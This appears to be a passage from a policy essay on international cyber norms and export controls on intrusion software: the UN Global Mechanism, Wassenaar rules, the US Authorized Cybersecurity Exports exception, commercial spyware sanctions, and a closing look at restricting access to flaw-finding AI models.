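States now discuss these questions in a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the forum inherited eleven voluntary norms, including the one on infrastructure. It also inherited an old dispute between states that want to carry out the existing norms and states that want new binding rules. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Any single state could block an applicant without giving a reason.

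At the July session, several delegations raised attacks on energy, water and health services, and states complained that some governments use proxies for deniability, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of the forum's two working groups for 7–11 December 2026. One group will deal with new threats to critical infrastructure. EU Cyber Direct thinks the forum is more likely to clarify how existing norms apply than to write new ones. Clarifying the norms could address Lin's complaints about definitions and thresholds, but the forum decides by consensus, so Russia could block any text that would make the attack on Poland a clear breach.

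### The pledge on commercial theft

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give companies a competitive advantage. The G20 leaders adopted almost the same wording two months later.

This pledge restricts what a state may do with stolen data, not the weapon used to steal it. Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer copies the plans of an American jet engine. The pledge forbids this if the purpose is to help a Chinese manufacturer win customers, but not if the plans are for the air force. The program that copied them could be the same in both cases. Basing the rule on purpose probably made agreement easier, because neither government had to give up spying for national security. It also makes breaches harder to prove, since the victim has to show why the thief wanted the data.

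Lin thought the pledge noteworthy because China had never made such an explicit statement on the subject, but he observed that it did not mention destructive attacks on infrastructure. Litwak and King reported that the two countries were also discussing a ban on peacetime attacks against each other's critical infrastructure. Some American experts called the pledge on theft a "sea change", while others pointed out that China had made similar statements during years of large-scale theft.

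The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign to steal business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said China had broken its pledge. The pledge may have reduced theft for a time, but this evidence doesn't show that it did, or that any effect lasted.

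### Hotlines and denial-of-service attacks

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, require less of states than norms do. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a secure telephone line between senior officials for cyber crises, to use their existing nuclear risk reduction centres to ask each other about incidents, and to share technical signs of malicious activity.

Lin wrote that, as far as he knew, this was the only cyber confidence-building measure in existence, but there were others. In December 2013 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members include the United States and Russia, adopted a set of voluntary measures that included consultations and rapid communication between governments. Lin discusses two of them later in the same chapter but calls them proposals. He may have left them out because they were voluntary, or because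 states had not yet put them into practice.

Lin doubts that hotlines would help much. Cyber weapons depend on stealth and deception, so each side has reason to distrust what the other says during a crisis. Hotlines also need political will. The Chinese military failed to answer several tests of its hotline with the United States and did not respond when American commanders tried to reach it after a US reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

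In May 2024 the UN launched a worldwide directory of contacts for cyber incidents to address the problem of unanswered calls. Its secretariat tests every six months whether the contacts respond. The directory may prevent some confusion, but it gives governments no reason to believe what a contact tells them.

Lin has similar doubts about a ban on distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many hijacked computers overwhelm a target with requests. These attacks can cripple an organisation while they last, but they do no permanent damage. Private groups can launch powerful ones, so attacks would continue even if every government obeyed the ban, and a victim might still blame another state.

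The Danish Defence Intelligence Service says that NoName057(16), a group with links to the Russian state, carried out denial-of-service attacks on Danish websites before the 2025 local elections. Under a ban, Russia could say that the group had acted alone, and Denmark would need evidence of more than links to prove otherwise.

### Microsoft's norms and bug bounties

In December 2014 Microsoft proposed six norms for governments. States would not plant vulnerabilities in companies' products, and they would report the vulnerabilities they found to the makers rather than stockpile them. Any cyber weapons they developed would be limited, precise and not reusable. They would also work against the spread of such weapons, limit offensive operations to avoid a "mass event", and help companies respond to attacks. Lin notes that Microsoft had a commercial motive, since customers are less willing to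 use a product they distrust.

Lin reads these norms as restricting only weapons that exploit flaws in the design or programming of products already in use. The norms would hamper zero-day attacks, which are among the most powerful, but an attacker could still exploit a mistake in how the victim had set up a system, such as a port left open, or use a legitimate feature in an unexpected way. Denial-of-service attacks would also be allowed unless the attacker had used such a flaw to take over the computers that launched them. Lin probably understates how much the norms would restrict, because their limits on precision and on mass events would apply to any weapon, whatever kind of weakness it exploited.

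Lin later took up an idea close to Microsoft's third norm. In their 2017 article, he, Bellovin and Landau examined how attackers could confine a weapon's effects to its intended target and make the weapon harder for others to reuse. Such restraint is more modest than a ban, and a state could exercise it without waiting for its rivals to agree.

Companies can also reduce the supply of vulnerabilities. Under a bug bounty programme, a company pays people who report flaws in its products, so that it can repair them before anyone uses them in an attack. Lin considers this a market-based way to inhibit the development of cyber weapons, but says nobody yet knows how well it works. People who find flaws can also sell them on the black market. In the 2025 UN report, governments expressed concern about a growing market in vulnerabilities and ready-made tools for breaking into computers.

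## Export controls on intrusion software

Governments can also restrict the trade in cyber weapons through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends listed equipment, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many countries base their controls on a list drawn up by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and almost every EU country. Members agree on the list by consensus, but the arrangement is not a treaty, and each member writes its own rules and decides whether to grant a licence.

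For years the list restricted some defensive technology. Lin explains that withholding this technology from undesirable countries made them easier to attack and spy on. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, trace concern about offensive tools to the Arab Spring of 2011, when reports emerged that Western companies had supplied surveillance technology to governments accused of serious human rights violations. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American think tank, describes how the Ethiopian government used a product of Gamma International, a company based in Britain and Germany, against a citizen in Maryland.

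The British and French governments had drawn particular criticism for allowing such exports. Each proposed a new control, and the Wassenaar members adopted both in December 2013. The French control covers systems that monitor internet traffic, and the British one concerns intrusion software.

### What the 2013 agreement controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

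The controls apply to systems that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the intrusion software itself. Suppose a company sells a police force a console that builds a spying program, sends it to a suspect's phone and collects the messages the program copies. The company needs a licence to export the console but not the spying program.

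Lin pointed out in 2016 that the payload, which does the harm, was therefore unaffected. A company could freely export a destructive payload as long as it did not package it with a means of penetration. Lin wrote that the reason for this was unknown. In a 2018 draft paper, *Using International Export Controls to Bolster Cyber Defenses*, he and Joel Trachtman, a scholar of international law, wrote that the structure was meant to spare innocent research into flaws and their repair. If intrusion software itself needed a licence, an analyst who found a new specimen on a customer's computer could not send it to a colleague abroad without one.

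The gap probably matters little for ordinary spyware, since a police force wants the whole working system. It matters more for sabotage, because a government that can already break into a power station's systems might want to buy only a payload for the station's controllers, which takes specialised engineering knowledge to write.

### Why the definition catches defenders

Even with this structure, the 2013 text covered much of what defenders do. For example, a bank might have security staff in New York, London and Singapore who hand over to one another around the clock. If criminals are attacking the bank through a network of hijacked computers, and the New York team has software that can take over the criminals' control channel, the team needs to pass that software to Singapore at the end of its shift. If the software counts as a means of commanding intrusion software, the team needs an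 export licence, which may take weeks. Under American law, even showing the software to a foreign colleague in the New York office can count as an export.

Lin and Trachtman quote the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the text of the controls would have required licences for "nearly anyone involved in defensive security activities". They also cite the researchers Sergey Bratus, Michael Locasto and Anna Shubina, who objected that legitimate programs often have to get past a computer's protections to work. Tools that check software for errors may also generate exploits automatically. The researchers argued that the controls restricted the main way all software research makes progress.

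A better definition is hard to write. One approach is to cover only complete systems whose design shows an intent to break into computers. Lin and Trachtman compare this with export rules for vehicles. A truck tyre could go on a mobile missile launcher, but governments do not ordinarily restrict tyres. But a programmer may easily assemble an attack system from unrestricted parts. The alternative is to judge each component by what it can do, whatever its maker intended. This covers the parts, but also tools that system administrators and penetration testers use every day.

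Lin and Trachtman suggest asking whether a component is critical to an attack system and whether it is scarce enough for a restriction to make a difference. Few components are likely to pass both tests. A zero-day exploit might, but a defender who finds one needs to send it to the maker of the flawed product, who may well be abroad. Restrictions would also hamper bug bounties.

Other researchers had proposed exceptions for particular kinds of software, including debuggers, which let a programmer examine a program as it runs, and tools for testing a system's security. Lin and Trachtman note that each exception might let something dangerous through. They expect that governments and the security industry will have to keep adjusting the rules together.

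### The American rule

EU members adopted the 2013 controls routinely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), but the United States took more than eight years. In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It promised favourable treatment for many subsidiaries of American companies and for some trusted partners. It also planned to generally refuse licences for items with zero-day capabilities, a policy that Lin and Trachtman say went beyond the Wassenaar text.

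The bureau received almost 300 comments, according to the history of the rule in the Federal Register (2022). Many commenters said the proposal covered more than governments had intended and placed a heavy burden on legitimate security work. Many also feared that the control on technical knowledge could cripple research. The bureau dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate.

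In December 2017 Wassenaar published three changes. The members rewrote part of the control to refer to "command and control", to single out tools that people can use maliciously. They exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. They also exempted products that only deliver basic software updates.

These changes would only partly help the bank's New York team. The exemption for incident response covers technical knowledge, so the team could explain the attack to Singapore without a licence, but the exemption does not cover the software the team also needs to send. Bromley and Maletta add that the new notes do not explicitly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits, and that some governments seem to use the controls to regulate advanced versions of both.

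The United States finally adopted the controls through BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), an interim rule that took effect in March 2022. The bureau issued the final version that May. The rule combined the controls with a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence.

The exception is still in force in the August 2026 text of the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. It excludes all exports to a short list of countries. For a longer list of less trusted countries, it excludes nearly all exports to governments and people acting for them. In some of these countries it also excludes private recipients other than banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, unless the export is meant to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The bank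 could therefore share its software much more freely than under the 2015 proposal.

Exporters also lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that a recipient will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without the owner's permission. Lin's definition of a cyber weapon includes the same three kinds of harm, but it depends on what the programmer designed the software to do, while this rule depends on what the user plans to do with it. Focusing on the user's plans avoids much of the difficulty of defining the software, but it also means the control's effectiveness depends on how well the exporter knows the customer.

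In 2022 the bureau added the same condition to its licence exception for encryption products. Otherwise a company could have added encryption to an intrusion tool and exported it under that exception. One commenter objected that companies would have to find out whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before discussing a flaw. The bureau agreed that they sometimes would, but kept the requirement because it did not want those governments to get the tools through intermediaries.

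### Clearing the recipient instead of the country

Lin and Trachtman wrote their draft before the United States had adopted any of this, and they proposed a more thorough change. Export controls began with physical weapons, which a government can usually control on its own territory, but software crosses borders at almost no cost. A government may also control computers abroad, for instance through foreign investment, and fail to control those at home. They would therefore approve each recipient based on its own record, wherever it is.

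A verified end-user could be a company's foreign branch, a partner in software development or a customer, including a police or intelligence agency. If exporters could supply many such recipients without separate licences, a broad definition of controlled software would do less harm. The United States already had a similar programme for India and China, in which officials approved recipients in advance. Officials reviewed each recipient's record and relationships with other companies, and recipients had to accept inspections. The programme had drawn criticism and had not spread to other countries.

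Lin and Trachtman set three conditions for clearing a recipient:

- Investigators would check its safeguards and what it planned to do with the software. The recipient and its employees would sign contracts not to disclose the software in violation of the exporting country's law.
- It would accept monitoring and audits by the exporting country's government, or by private firms or local officials whom that government had approved.
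- Its own government would agree to enforce these duties and not to interfere with them.

The host government's pledge is the most demanding of these. A security firm can hardly refuse an order from its own country's intelligence service, so the government would have to promise not to give one. In return, its companies would get better access to security software and expertise. Lin and Trachtman acknowledge that much would depend on making the promise binding and on punishing both the firm and the government that received the software. But exporters have the least reason to trust promises from the governments most likely to want the software for attacks.

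Punishment would require evidence of which government had carried out an attack and which verified firm had leaked the software. Lin and Trachtman suggest identifying the firm by comparing programming style, much as scholars compare a play of unknown authorship with Shakespeare's known works. Recent research had shown that this was more feasible than people had thought, even with compiled code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. An exporter could also hide a watermark in the program. A thief who knew about the watermark could try to remove it, though this would be harder if the exporter had supplied only compiled code.

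The scheme would need an organisation to revise the list, monitor compliance and settle disputes over what it covers. Lin and Trachtman consider an expanded Wassenaar Arrangement, a new UN agency and the World Trade Organization. They leave open whether the rules should be legally binding. They want companies to have a say because they think the 2013 text suffered from a lack of consultation. One possible model is the International Labour Organization, in which employers and workers take part alongside governments.

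Lin and Trachtman describe restraint in this trade as a "weakest-link" public good. If one capable supplier keeps selling, buyers can turn to it and the others' restraint is wasted. Success also makes cheating more tempting, as it does in a cartel. In 2018 the states outside Wassenaar with strong software industries included China, Israel, Iran and North Korea. (The draft adds South Korea, which is a member.) Lin and Trachtman would withhold intrusion software from states that stayed out, following the example of the Basel Convention, which forbids its parties to trade hazardous waste with outsiders. They recognise that some states might prefer to accept this penalty and remain free to export.

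The weakest-link model probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because intrusion tools are not interchangeable. A buyer who loses the best supplier may have to pay more or accept a tool that fails against the newest phones. Lin and Trachtman themselves think controls may be unable to counter the home-grown capabilities of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but would have more effect on countries with weaker capabilities.

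The draft was about strengthening cyber defences in general, but the published article, *Diagonal Export Controls to Counter Diagonal Transnational Attacks on Civil Society* (Lin and Trachtman, 2020), focuses on how liberal states can protect their civil society institutions from hacking by foreign governments. Like the draft, it proposes refining export controls so that they protect more and disrupt software development less.

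The proposal is more compatible with Lin's pessimism of 2016 than it may seem, because it would restrict the trade in finished products and leave alone the expertise that his chapter had called impossible to control. The chapter also predicted that American decisions on selling cyber weapons to another country would depend more on that country's perceived intentions than on what the software could do. The proposal applies the same thinking to companies by clearing individual recipients. Lin was still cautious in 2018, when he and Trachtman conceded that difficulties in enforcing the proposal "may minimize its practical import".

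### Commercial spyware since the proposal

The market in commercial spyware provides some evidence of what controls on sellers can do. In August 2025 Bromley and Maletta counted 43 spyware companies in 18 states, with 25 of them in India, Israel and Italy. India and Italy belong to Wassenaar, and Israel applies its list without being a member. The count may well miss companies in China and Russia, where less information is available. Even so, a market with so few sellers is closer to having a choke point than the skills and computers that Lin had in mind.

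Lin reports that VUPEN, a leading seller of vulnerabilities, responded to the controls by deciding to sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries. FinFisher, which makes the spyware FinSpy, reportedly responded by moving that work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Licensing also depends on governments' willingness to refuse licences. The Greek government admitted that it had licensed Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Since 2021, EU law has allowed governments to require licences for unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for repression, but Bromley and Maletta found no reports that any government or company had triggered this provision. Transfers of spyware within the EU need no licence. Yet, according to Lawfare, a European Parliament inquiry found that several member states had broken EU law by using Pegasus, spyware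 made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

The United States has acted against the companies directly. In November 2021 it put NSO on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send the company American technology. It added four companies in the Intellexa and Cytrox groups in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on people and firms linked to Intellexa in 2024. A presidential order in March 2023 restricted American agencies' purchases of risky commercial spyware. According to Bromley and Maletta, many observers believe the American export controls and sanctions have significantly affected the companies. In May 2025 the Trump administration reportedly decided to keep NSO on the list.

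These measures partly avoid the weakest-link problem. The United States did not need the agreement of every country that makes spyware, because the companies wanted American technology, banking services and customers. The same pressure would have much less effect on a company that could manage without them, and none on a government that writes its own tools.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar members have reportedly found it harder to agree on adding new technologies to their control list. In September 2025 the EU responded by adding to its own list items that the international groups had not adopted. Britain and France launched separate talks in 2024, the Pall Mall Process, which produced a code of practice for states in April 2025.

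Some companies also appear to run spyware on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet. Because the customer never receives a copy, governments have to decide whether an export has taken place.

### Restricting access to AI models

AI systems that find and exploit flaws could be easier to control if they run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off access. None of this is possible once a customer has a copy. The developer could also give access to trusted defenders first, much as Lin and Trachtman would clear verified end-users, so that the defenders could repair flaws before attackers had the same help. If only a few developers could build the most capable models, their servers would be the kind of choke point that Lin could not find in 2016.

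However, some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. If even one developer published a sufficiently capable model, attackers could use it to get around the other developers' restrictions. Until then, the restrictions would give defenders time to find and repair flaws, though the benefit would depend on how quickly they did so.
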